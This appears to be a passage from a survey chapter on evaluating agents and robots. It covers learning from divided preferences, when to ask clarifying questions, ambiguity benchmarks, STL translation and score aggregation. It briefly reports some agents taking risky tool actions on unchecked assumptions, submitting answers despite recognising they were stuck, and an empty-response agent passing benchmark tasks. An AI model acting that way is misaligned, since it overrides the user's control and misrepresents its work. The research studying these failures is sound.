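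Halpern and colleagues argue for learning several rewards, because optimising one pushes a system towards the majority's choice every time, even if 40% of people want something else. They learn a small set of weighted reward functions. Each function picks one option from a pair, and the weights are chosen so that the total for each option matches the share of people who chose it. For the two routes, a reward with weight 0.6 that favours the dry route and one with weight 0.4 that favours the wet route would match the split perfectly. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer. On four datasets, two to four such rewards matched the answers better than any single reward that picks one option per pair. Halpern and colleagues keep the set small partly because a separate model for every user could create echo chambers.

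A single Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a 60-40 split, so their comparison shows that several rewards can represent a divided population, but not that one reward has to predict the answers badly. The method also assumes that every person has a fixed preference. If the split came from confusing buttons, the method would give a weight of 0.4 to a preference that nobody has. Pairwise answers also don't show what share of people would put each option first among many. Rankings provide more information, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses them to learn several reward functions for robots.

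Some researchers prioritise the worst-off group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting under-represents some social groups, and describes methods such as MaxMin-RLHF that account for groups during training.

Each position implies a different score. In the example where people want different things, the 60 people with w = 5 each lose 6.4 points when the robot takes the wet route, and the 40 with w = 0.5 each lose 2.6 when it takes the dry one. The table shows the average regret per trip, measured for each person against the route they like best.

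| Robot's behaviour | Regret, w = 5 | Regret, w = 0.5 | Average over people | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dry | 0 | 2.6 | 1.04 | 2.6 |
| Wet on 40% of trips | 2.56 | 1.56 | 2.16 | 2.56 |
| Wet on 29% of trips | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Each person's preferred route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that doesn't know whom it is serving minimises average regret by always taking the dry route, but minimises worst-group regret by taking the wet route on 29% of trips. Matching the 60-40 split exactly gives higher average regret than always taking the dry route, and worst-group regret that is hardly lower. So a well-calibrated prediction of people's answers is not enough to decide how to act. Regret also avoids the objection to maximising the lowest reward, because adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't change their regret.

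The last row holds only if a route affects only the person receiving the parcel. In a shared building, wheel marks bother everyone who uses the corridor, so the robot can't satisfy both groups by learning each person's w.

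## Handling ambiguous instructions

A delivery robot's owner tells it, "Take it to Sam's office", but two people called Sam work in the building. The robot has to notice that there are two Sams, decide whether to ask, ask a question that distinguishes them, use the answer, and act sensibly if no answer comes. A benchmark that reports only whether the parcel reached the right office can't show which step went wrong.

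### Ambiguous, incomplete, vague or mistaken

| Problem | Instruction | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Take it to Sam's office" (there are two Sams) | "Sam in sales or Sam in design?" |
| Missing information | "Deliver this" (the parcel has no label) | "Who is it for?" |
| Vagueness | "Bring it soon" | "Is 20 minutes soon enough?" |
| False presupposition | "Take it up to the fifth floor" (there are four floors) | "There is no fifth floor. Who is it for?" |

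When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot can offer its distinct readings as options. When information is missing, the robot may not know what the options are. A vague word such as "soon" has an ordinary meaning but no exact boundary. If the instruction rests on a false presupposition, choosing between readings doesn't help, so the robot has to tell the owner about the mistake.

Researchers use the terms "vague", "underspecified" and "ambiguous" inconsistently, so two benchmarks for "ambiguity" can test different things. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts a requirement with a missing number as vague. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) would call it underspecified, and excludes requests with several valid readings.

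Early benchmarks gave language models short questions to clarify. According to a comparison by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *DRIFT-BENCH*, CLAMBER (2024), for example, covered ambiguous wording with one round of clarification and no tools. AmbiK (2025) pairs each ambiguous instruction for a kitchen robot with an unambiguous version. Most newer benchmarks test agents, language models that use tools over many steps. Drift-Bench covers operating systems, databases and online services, with four kinds of fault: an unclear goal, a false premise, a missing or wrong parameter, and an ambiguous expression. DiscoBench, from *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), tests search agents on tasks with one to three problems each, such as two people who fit the same description.

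### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the owner means the first Sam with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. A correct delivery is worth 10 points, a wrong one 0, and a question costs 1 point of the owner's time. If the robot guesses the likelier Sam, it earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it asks, it earns 10 − 1 = 9. Asking pays as long as a question costs less than 3. In general,

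value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Best result without asking | Result after asking, before its cost | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Odds of 0.95 and 0.05 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both Sams share an office | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot mishears 10% of answers | 7 | 9 | 2 |
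| The owner replies half the time | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| A wrong delivery costs 30 | 0 (keep the parcel) | 10 | 10 |

An ambiguous instruction is not always worth asking about. If the Sams share an office, asking which one the owner means provides 0.88 bits of information but doesn't change where the robot goes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes training agents by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable. Rewarding only the reduction in uncertainty would not be enough, because it would also reward the question about the Sams.

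Pu and colleagues apply a similar idea when they classify missing details by their effect on outcomes. They take tasks from three agent benchmarks, delete one or two pieces of information and run agents on each altered task several times. If every run fails, the missing information is outcome-critical. If some runs succeed but the outcomes vary, it is divergent. If every run succeeds, it is benign, because the agents could work out what was missing. When every run fails in the same way, the deletion may have created a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users. Pu and colleagues filter out such cases. The classes depend on the agents, since a detail that is benign for an agent that searches the company's files may be critical for one that doesn't.

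They also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. In different prompts, the user was waiting to answer, was working on other things but available, or was very busy. The original prompt didn't mention the user's time. The table covers 300 runs on tool-use tasks. The gain is the increase in the average share of checkpoints passed. The last two columns give 10 points for a completed task, with proportional credit for partial progress, and subtract 1 or 4 points for each question.

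| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain (points) | Net value, question costs 1 | Net value, question costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 502 | −296 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 | 473 | −250 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 513 | −45 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 | 377 | 5 |

With a penalty of 1 per question, the original prompt does best, narrowly ahead of the one that encouraged the most questions. With a penalty of 4, asking is worthwhile only under the "very busy" prompt. A benchmark therefore can't show which behaviour is better unless it specifies the penalty. Pu and colleagues measure the value and cost of information separately and leave combining them to future work.

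### Lucky guesses and needless questions

Suppose three robots each make 100 deliveries. Half the instructions are clear, and the other half are to go to "Sam's office". The first robot never asks and always goes to the more likely Sam. The second asks every time. The third asks for clarification on 40 of the 50 unclear instructions, guesses the other ten and gets seven right.

| Robot | Correct deliveries | Share of unclear instructions noticed | Questions | Ask-F1 | Net value |
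|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 85 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 850 |
| Always asks | 100 | 100% | 100 | 67% | 900 |
| Selective | 97 | 80% | 40 | 89% | 930 |

If only completion is scored, the robot that never asks gets full credit for 35 lucky guesses. In a building where the owner usually meant the other Sam, it would guess correctly only 15 times out of 50. If only detection is scored, the robot that always asks looks perfect, although half its questions are unnecessary. Scoring completion doesn't penalise those questions either.

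Ask-F1 is the main metric of HiL-Bench, which Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) present in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* It combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions address:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. However, the metric ignores stakes, so missing a question about a confidential parcel lowers the score as much as missing one about a newspaper.

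### How benchmarks make instructions unclear

Unclear requests from real people rarely come with a record of what the person meant. Most benchmark designers therefore start with a clear task and remove or change part of it, so that they know the right answer. Besides LHAW and HiL-Bench, three programming benchmarks do this: Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), ClarEval (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) and ClarifyCodeBench (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

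| Benchmark | Starting point | How the designers make it unclear | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | 500 real software issues | GPT-4o shortens the text | Comparison with naturally unclear issues |
| HiL-Bench | 300 software and database tasks | Annotators remove, blur or contradict details | Five or six rounds of human review |
| LHAW | Tasks from three agent benchmarks | A language model picks details to delete | Trial runs by agents |
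| ClarEval | 750 programming problems | GPT-4o removes goals or conditions, or makes terms vague | Ratings against Stack Overflow questions |
| ClarifyCodeBench | 419 programming problems | Two doctoral students delete details | The students check each other's work |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that issues shortened by GPT-4o had less detail than real unclear issues, which still tend to include code, error messages, links and unfinished thoughts. An agent may notice missing information more easily in a short summary than in a long, messy report that lacks one essential detail. The researchers didn't test agents on the real unclear issues because those had no verified complete version.

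ClarEval's rewrites look more natural. Two experts who didn't know the source gave 50 of them an average of 4.12 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.25 for real Stack Overflow questions. The gap was not statistically significant, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest difference. The ratings also don't show whether real people leave out the same information that GPT-4o does.

Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail in an instruction with a vague phrase such as "the file" could make the task harder for agents than deleting the detail. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about the vague phrase, but they recognised more easily when a detail was missing.

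Deleting text from a task doesn't always make it ambiguous. In one of ClarifyCodeBench's published examples, the task is to find a shortest palindrome that starts with a given string. The annotators deleted a sample in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA", and the model then produced a palindrome that was too long. The remaining text still specified a shortest palindrome, so a careful reader wouldn't have needed to ask for clarification. Benchmark designers could catch such cases by having people attempt the edited task and state what else they would need to know.

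Deleting text also guarantees that the simulated user has an answer, because the benchmark kept what it deleted, whereas a real user may never have thought about the matter. Vagueness and ambiguity that nobody added on purpose are common enough to study directly. Fang, Jin and colleagues identified 229 cases of vagueness and 200 of ambiguity in the evaluation data for one existing translation dataset, although a program had written the sentences in it.

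### Noticing the gap and deciding to ask

The models in these experiments now have stronger successors, so the results are more useful for comparing the benchmarks than for judging current systems.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents ask for clarification at the right times by giving them either a full issue or a shortened one. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one said asking was critical to success. The table shows how often agents asked about a full issue (needless) and how often they failed to ask about a shortened one (missed). The researchers looked only at the first three turns.

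| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the strong prompt, Llama missed the fewest shortened issues, but only because it asked about nearly everything. Qwen never asked and still had an accuracy of 50%. Both faults would be hard to see without the full issues as a control. ClarifyCodeBench and HiL-Bench lack this control because every task in them has something missing, though HiL-Bench does penalise irrelevant questions.

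An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed the problem. Elfeki and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in failed runs and sorted the failures into three categories. In 45% of the failures classed under "alignment", the model recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Benchmark designers could measure whether agents notice unclear instructions, separately from whether they decide to ask, by adding a test in which agents can mark the unclear parts of a task without penalty.

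HiL-Bench makes gaps in the instructions harder to notice by hiding them until the agent starts work. Each task contains three to five gaps, called blockers. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For instance, a database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. A benchmark that tests only the first reply would miss most of the model's ability to find gaps.

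Before including a task, Elfeki and colleagues checked that agents almost never passed it without asking questions and that at least one model usually passed it when given all the information. The next table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
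|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 18.8% | 72% | 3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 28.7% | 64% | 2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 52.7% | 88% | 7% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 69% | 12% | 28.2% |

Completion falls so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in only 15% of attempts. The fall therefore exaggerates how often agents fail to ask about a given gap.

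Ask-F1 and completion also rank the models differently on the software tasks, where Opus had the lowest Ask-F1 but completed the most tasks. Only 28% of its questions were relevant, which lowered its Ask-F1 but didn't stop it from finishing. Whether it did better than the other models depends on how much each question burdens the user.

Elfeki and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. The reward was 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. The model improved in both Ask-F1 and completion, and training on database tasks also helped on software tasks and vice versa. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold stays the same however busy the user is, so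 a model trained this way might ask too much in one workplace and too little in another.

### Asking the right question

ClarifyCodeBench lists the key questions for each task, between one and three of them. The model may ask one question per round until it writes its code. Fang, Li and colleagues score the questions with a turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), which gives more credit to key questions asked early:

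TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to n] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to min(n, K)].

Here n is the number of questions asked, K is the number of key questions, and hᵢ is 1 if question i is a new key question and 0 otherwise. A separate score, optimal round adherence (ORA), is 1 if the model uses one round per key question plus a final round for the code. It falls to 0.5 if the model uses half or one and a half times that number of rounds. The table shows both scores for a task with three key questions.

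| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | TKQR | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then stop | 1 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Key, key, irrelevant | 2 of 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Irrelevant, key, key, key | 3 of 3 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Key, key, key | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TKQR gives full marks to a model that stops after one key question, because the second sum in its formula covers only as many questions as the model asked. A model that asks one wasted question and then resolves every gap scores lower. ORA reduces the reward for stopping early but does not account for what the questions are about. Neither score is a substitute for the share of gaps resolved.

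The best model in the experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a TKQR of 0.30 and an ORA of 0.50. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Extra reasoning before each reply didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose TKQR stayed at 0.12. Models were better at asking about units and numerical precision than about tie-breaking rules or the order of operations. The simulated user replies that there is no ambiguity whenever a question isn't on the list, so some sensible questions may have gone unrewarded.

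ClarEval measures speed by the average turn on which a model clarifies a missing condition. This average excludes conditions that the model never clarifies, so it can favour models that leave the difficult ones unresolved. CodeLlama-70B averaged 1.60 turns and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.90, but CodeLlama recovered only 38.5% of the missing conditions, compared with 93.0% for Opus. Li, Wu and Chang correct for this with efficiency-adjusted recall. Each condition clarified on turn t contributes 1 / log₂(t + 1), each one never clarified contributes 0, and the total is divided by the number of missing conditions. Opus scores 0.605 and CodeLlama scores 0.279. Because unresolved conditions stay in the denominator, this measure doesn't reward stopping early, whereas TKQR does.

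On ClarEval, GPT5-Coder had the highest efficiency-adjusted recall (0.722), partly because it put several questions into one message, which ClarEval rewards because it counts turns. LHAW's language-model judge treats such compound questions as a fault, and it found problems with question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. ClarifyCodeBench doesn't allow compound questions. One message with three short questions may well be easier for a busy person than three interruptions, but testing this would require measuring people's time.

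Agents can also ask fewer questions by looking things up first. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, yet they got about the same amount of new information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately. Similarly, the delivery robot should check the staff directory before asking where Sam's office is.

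### Using the answer

To test how well agents use answers, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required them to ask about every shortened issue. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. These ratios also include issues that an agent could have solved without any answer. A cleaner measure is the share of the loss that the answers recover:

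(score with questions − score without questions) / (score with full information − score without questions).

In LHAW's tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% with full information, 47% with details missing, and 78% with details missing but the option to ask for them. Asking therefore recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost, or 58%. This figure may understate how well Opus used the answers, because the way LHAW selected tasks guaranteed the 100% baseline. It used only tasks that Opus and two other models had each completed at least once in three attempts, so Opus might score lower on a fresh run with full information.

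Gain per question, LHAW's measure of efficiency, can favour agents that ask too little. On simulated office work, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.24 points per question and Opus only 0.08. But Opus gained 7.1 points in total and Gemini 4.8, so Opus would be the better choice if questions took little effort to answer.

Letting an agent ask clarifying questions can make it perform worse. In Drift-Bench, the option to ask raised success by an average of 20 points on operating-system and database tasks with missing or wrong parameters, but lowered it by 25 points on online-service tasks with ambiguous expressions. Bao and colleagues found that agents with this option sometimes broke the strict format the services required, or mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up. Benchmarks should therefore test the same agent on the same tasks with and without the option to ask.

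### Acting when no answer comes

If nobody answers, the robot's best action depends on the stakes. In the original example, guessing is worth 7 and keeping the parcel is worth 0, so the robot should guess. If a wrong delivery is worth −30, guessing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the robot should keep the parcel until someone replies.

Drift-Bench comes closest to testing this. Its safe action rate is the share of tasks with high-risk tools in which the agent asked before using such a tool or never used one. The rate was nearly 60% when the user's goal was unclear, but only about 29% when the request rested on a false premise or had missing or wrong parameters. Agents thus often took risky actions based on assumptions they could have checked. An agent that never does anything scores 100%, so the rate needs to be reported alongside task success.

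Bao and colleagues also simulated users who answered questions in different ways. Agents succeeded about 57% of the time with users who avoided giving details, compared with more than 67% with users who answered logically or impulsively. To test agents with users who don't answer at all, designers could have the simulated owner ignore some questions and score the agent's next action using the same values as for the other deliveries.

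### Clarifying a formal specification

When the robot turns an instruction into a formula, it can show the owner its interpretation before acting. *nl2spec* (2023) describes a system that splits a translation into parts, each linking some words to a piece of the formula. Suppose the owner says "Keep off the wet floor and go to Sam's office", and the system links the first five words to "always not wet". If the owner only wants the robot to avoid the wet floor until it reaches the office, they can change that part to "not wet until office" without rewriting the rest. The paper includes a user study and concludes that people can use the system efficiently. The user must still notice that a part is wrong, so a benchmark should measure how often people overlook mistakes as well as how quickly they correct them.

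ClarifySTL asks questions in ordinary language instead. It produces formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to operators such as "always" and "eventually". It first checks the user's instruction for vague or missing times, numbers and conditions, and asks the user to specify them. If it then finds the instruction ambiguous, it translates it several times, turns the resulting formulas back into English and asks the user about where they differ.

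Fang, Jin and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on 9,200 labelled sentences, using GPT-4o to introduce faults by rewriting sentences. Detection accuracy averaged 90.9%, and in a human evaluation the system clarified 93.8% of faulty requirements. On two translation datasets, its formulas scored 13 to 14 percentage points higher for matching the reference than those of the best earlier system. The fairest comparison is with other systems that can ask questions, because a direct translator never receives the missing information.

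The paper's own worked example shows why a benchmark has to check the final formula as well as the questions. A requirement says that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. Both questions are relevant, but the resulting formula is

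(eventually, within 10 to 150 seconds, x₁ > 0.2) implies (always, within 0 to 30 seconds, x₂ < 0.5).

This formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5, but in the clarified sentence x₂ should decrease by 0.5. The formula also starts the 30 seconds at time zero, which contradicts the user's answer. A score for detection or question quality would not reflect either error.

### One intended formula or a set of readings

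Most translation benchmarks, including those used for ClarifySTL, compare the output with one reference formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) instead requires every valid reading of a sentence. Its method uses a grammar-based parser to find up to 40 ways of grouping the words, turns each grouping into a formula, then merges equivalent formulas and adds their scores.

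One of their sentences, adapted to the robot, would be "Within 10 minutes, go to the lobby or go to the loading bay while avoiding wet floor." The phrase "while avoiding wet floor" may apply only to the loading bay (the narrow reading) or to both destinations (the wide reading). The table compares the two ways of scoring if the owner means the narrow reading. Set precision is the share of returned formulas that are valid readings, and set recall is the share of valid readings returned.

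| Formulas returned | Match with the intended formula | Set precision | Set recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| Wide | No | 100% | 50% |
| Narrow and wide | Undecided | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow, wide and two invalid ones | Undecided | 50% | 100% |

Comparison with one formula marks one of the first two translators right and the other wrong, although neither recognised the ambiguity and one was just lucky. Set scoring gives them the same score, but it doesn't check whether the owner gets the intended behaviour. Accepting any valid reading, as Andresel and colleagues did in their more lenient score for LTL translation, avoids penalising a reasonable choice but also rewards a translator that never mentions the alternative. A benchmark can use set scoring before the owner answers any questions and comparison with the intended formula afterwards.

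Fushimi and colleagues tested their method on 12 sentences, five of which were ambiguous, with 14 valid readings in total. The method found all 14 and returned a single formula for each of the other seven sentences. ChatGPT also returned 14 formulas for the ambiguous sentences, but only 11 were valid. The test is very small, it uses the kinds of sentence the method was built to handle, and the researchers listed the valid readings themselves. It also covers only ambiguity in sentence structure, and not, for example, ambiguity about which of two people named Sam is meant.

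A robot that knows the possible readings of an instruction can sometimes act without asking which one the user meant. Any trip that satisfies the wide reading above also satisfies the narrow one, so the robot can satisfy both by avoiding wet floor throughout. It needs to ask only if the dry trip takes much longer or no dry route exists.

If the robot has to choose, it needs to know how likely each reading is. One of the test sentences asks for a trip to B and then to C, each with its own time limit, "while avoiding A". The method gives a probability of 99% to the narrow reading, in which only the trip to C has to avoid A, and 1% to the wide reading, in which both trips do. With the values from the delivery example, a question would be worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the robot would never ask. But these probabilities come from the parser's grammar scores, not from what people meant. If 30% of people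 who use such a sentence mean the wide reading, the question is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. A benchmark that asks several people what they would mean by each sentence could test these probabilities with the log loss or Brier score, as with split preference answers.

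## Designing a benchmark for generalisation, query efficiency and ambiguity

Generalisation, query efficiency and the handling of ambiguity all depend on how a method uses people's time, so testing them separately can miss the trade-offs between them. Suppose the delivery robot has learned in the dry building and now makes ten trips in the new one, where taking the wet shortcut loses 4 points per trip. Five of the trips are to "Sam's office". On each of these, the owner means one Sam with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and a wrong delivery loses 10 points. Each answer from the owner loses 1 point for the time it takes.

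| How the robot uses answers | Answers | Lost to wet floor | Lost to wrong deliveries | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares six pairs of dry routes | 6 | 40 | 15 | 61 |
| Compares one wet shortcut with a dry route | 1 | 0.7 | 15 | 16.7 |
| The same, and asks "Which Sam?" five times | 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 6.7 |

Comparisons of dry routes give no information about the weight on wet floor. One comparison with a wet shortcut, which the robot can ask for before it enters a building with wet floors, saves about 39 points over the ten trips. A clarifying question saves 3 points on a single trip. Over a hundred trips, the comparison would save ten times as much, while each clarifying question would still save 3 points. The best way to divide a shared budget between comparisons and clarifying questions therefore depends on how many deliveries the benchmark includes.

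A benchmark could also ignore the ambiguity and always count the likelier Sam as correct. The robot that makes one comparison and guesses would then look efficient, with a total loss of only 1.7 points, and the robot that also asks about Sam would seem to waste five answers.

### Combining the scores

Suppose three methods have the following scores out of 100. The last four columns give weighted averages, with weights listed in the order generalisation, efficiency, ambiguity.

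| Method | Generalisation | Efficiency | Ambiguity | Equal weights | 30/30/40 | 25/50/25 | 25/25/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 65 | **68.3** | 68.0 | 63.8 | 67.5 |
| B | 60 | 95 | 30 | 61.7 | 58.5 | **70.0** | 53.8 |
| C | 65 | 40 | 95 | 66.7 | **69.5** | 60.0 | **73.8** |

Each method wins under some weights, and a small move away from equal weights is enough to put C ahead of A.

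The main argument for a single score is that a buyer has to pick one method anyway. A single score also stops developers from advertising only the test they won. It is easiest to defend when everything can be converted into the owner's points, as in the robot example, where the robot that asks about Sam does better as long as the penalty for an answer is less than 3 points. Because some owners are busier than others, a benchmark should give the total at several penalty levels.

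Details of the formula can matter as much as the weights. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up code whose overall score is a harmonic mean. A few near-zero results can dominate such a mean, and the ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight. Limiting how far any one task could lower the score changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. The ranking in *SQBench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace tasks, was more stable. Giving its three layers of tasks equal weights left nine of the top ten configurations in the top ten, though the order in the middle of the ranking was sensitive to the weights.

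Ranking one model above another when it wins on most measures avoids weighting the measures but can produce cycles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example with accuracy, speed and brevity on logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, but in 44 subjects adding one more model could reverse the order of two others.

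No voting rule fixes this in general. By Arrow's theorem of 1950, with three or more options, no rule can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences and keep the order of two options independent of the rest, unless a single voter decides everything. The problem disappears for some patterns of votes, such as when the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are from the point it ranks highest. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. A weighted sum of scores on fixed scales avoids both contradictions, but somebody has to choose the scales and weights.

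A Pareto front needs no weights. A method is on the front if no other method is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A, B and C are all on it, so it doesn't identify a winner, but it can reveal good compromises. For example, a fourth method scoring 70, 60 and 60 would also be on the front. No set of weights would rank it first, but it would be the only choice for an owner who requires at least 60 on every test.

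Fronts become less selective as designers add measures. If ten methods had unrelated random scores, about three would be on the front with two measures and about five with three. Small differences due to chance can also put a method on the front. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studied fronts of accuracy and cost for AI agents on seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 steps from one agent on a front to the next more expensive one, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On 48 programming tasks, the leading agent cost $171 and scored 14.6 percentage points higher than one that cost $34, but even this gap could have been due to chance.

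A table of separate scores preserves the most information, but it leaves readers to weigh the scores themselves and lets developers emphasise their best one. A table with confidence intervals works well alongside a mark for methods on the Pareto front, as in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and a total in the owner's points, calculated with several different deductions per answer.

### A design for the delivery robot

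1. Generate buildings in families. A family is one floor plan with four buildings that differ in wet patches, furniture and parcels. Methods learn in 100 families, developers tune in another 50, and 200 are for the final test. Some changes, such as rooms where people sleep, appear only in the test families.

2. Give each building an owner with a hidden intended reward. Most owners dislike wet floor to different degrees. Some also care about noise, and a few have unusual wishes, such as keeping the robot off carpet but not off wet floor. The rewards stay on a server that returns only the owners' answers and the final scores.

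3. Fix the meaning of each task before anyone writes the instruction. Writers then produce a clear version ("Take this to Sam Reed in sales") and an ambiguous one ("Take this to Sam"). In some buildings the two Sams share an office, so asking is pointless. Several people state what they would mean by each ambiguous version, and the benchmark draws the intended readings in those proportions.

4. Charge all answers to one budget in seconds of the owner's time. A pilot study with people sets the prices, for example 10 seconds for a comparison and 15 for a clarifying question. Ten minutes would then pay for 60 comparisons, or for 30 comparisons and 20 clarifying questions. Skipped queries also count. Each method runs with budgets of 2, 10 and 30 minutes and makes the same number of deliveries.

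5. Use several simulated owners and some real people. One simulated owner follows the Bradley-Terry model, one overlooks wet patches, one takes "better" to mean "faster" unless told otherwise, and one ignores half of all questions. A language model plays an owner who can hold a conversation. People then answer for 100 of the test buildings, chosen to include many wet shortcuts and ambiguous instructions, and the designers check whether the methods' ranking stays the same.

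6. Run the baselines in the table below under the same conditions as the methods.

| Baseline | Behaviour | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Picks comparisons at random from the same pool | The benefit of choosing queries |
| Never ask | Guesses the likeliest reading | The points available from guessing |
| Always ask | Asks about every instruction | The benefit of asking selectively |
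| Full information | Receives the intended reward and meaning | The loss due to the planner or training |
| Do nothing | Stays at its charger | The points available without any ability |

The last baseline can expose serious faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent using GPT-4o. Some requests were deliberately impossible, and the benchmark gave the agent credit for not carrying them out. A robot that stayed at its charger would likewise pass any task in which the owner mentions a fifth floor that doesn't exist, unless the benchmark also required it to point out the mistake.

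A benchmark should record computing costs separately, with raw counts as well as prices. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated one agent's cost as $41.76, compared with a published figure of $489.29. The difference came from how the two calculations treated text that the model had already processed and stored.

### One test for preference learners and translators

A benchmark can give preference learners and specification translators the same test if it fixes their inputs and outputs. Every method gets a map and the instruction, and can query the owner within the shared budget. It returns a function that scores any proposed route, and a common planner picks the highest-scoring route.

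A preference learner can return its reward function directly, but a translator that produces a formula also needs a rule for ranking routes. For example, it could rank every route that satisfies the formula above every route that violates it, and quicker routes above slower ones within each group. The robot would then still have a route to take when every route crosses wet floor.

Both kinds of error are now measured in regret, so the benchmark can compare the earlier regret of 1 from learning the wrong w with the regret of 3 from treating "keep off the wet floor" as a ban.

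Instructions and comparisons provide different information, so final regret alone would not show which method uses its information better. Methods that accept both should run with instructions only, with comparisons only, and with both. A combined method could get the form of the reward from the instruction and use comparisons to find w. Reward distance and logical equivalence can still help find the cause of an error, as can the freeze-and-retrain protocol for methods that train their own policy.

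### When held-out tasks reveal little

The design splits buildings by family because test tasks can be new but still too similar to the training tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, looked for this problem in three maths benchmarks and one with healthcare questions. They trained one copy of a language model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then scored both on the test questions. Their oracle performance gap is

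(score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) / score after training on test questions.

With reinforcement learning, the gap was between −0.8% and 1.1%, so seeing the test questions in advance gave almost no advantage. With supervised fine-tuning, it was between 5% and 36%. Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks no longer adequately measure generalisation for reinforcement learning.

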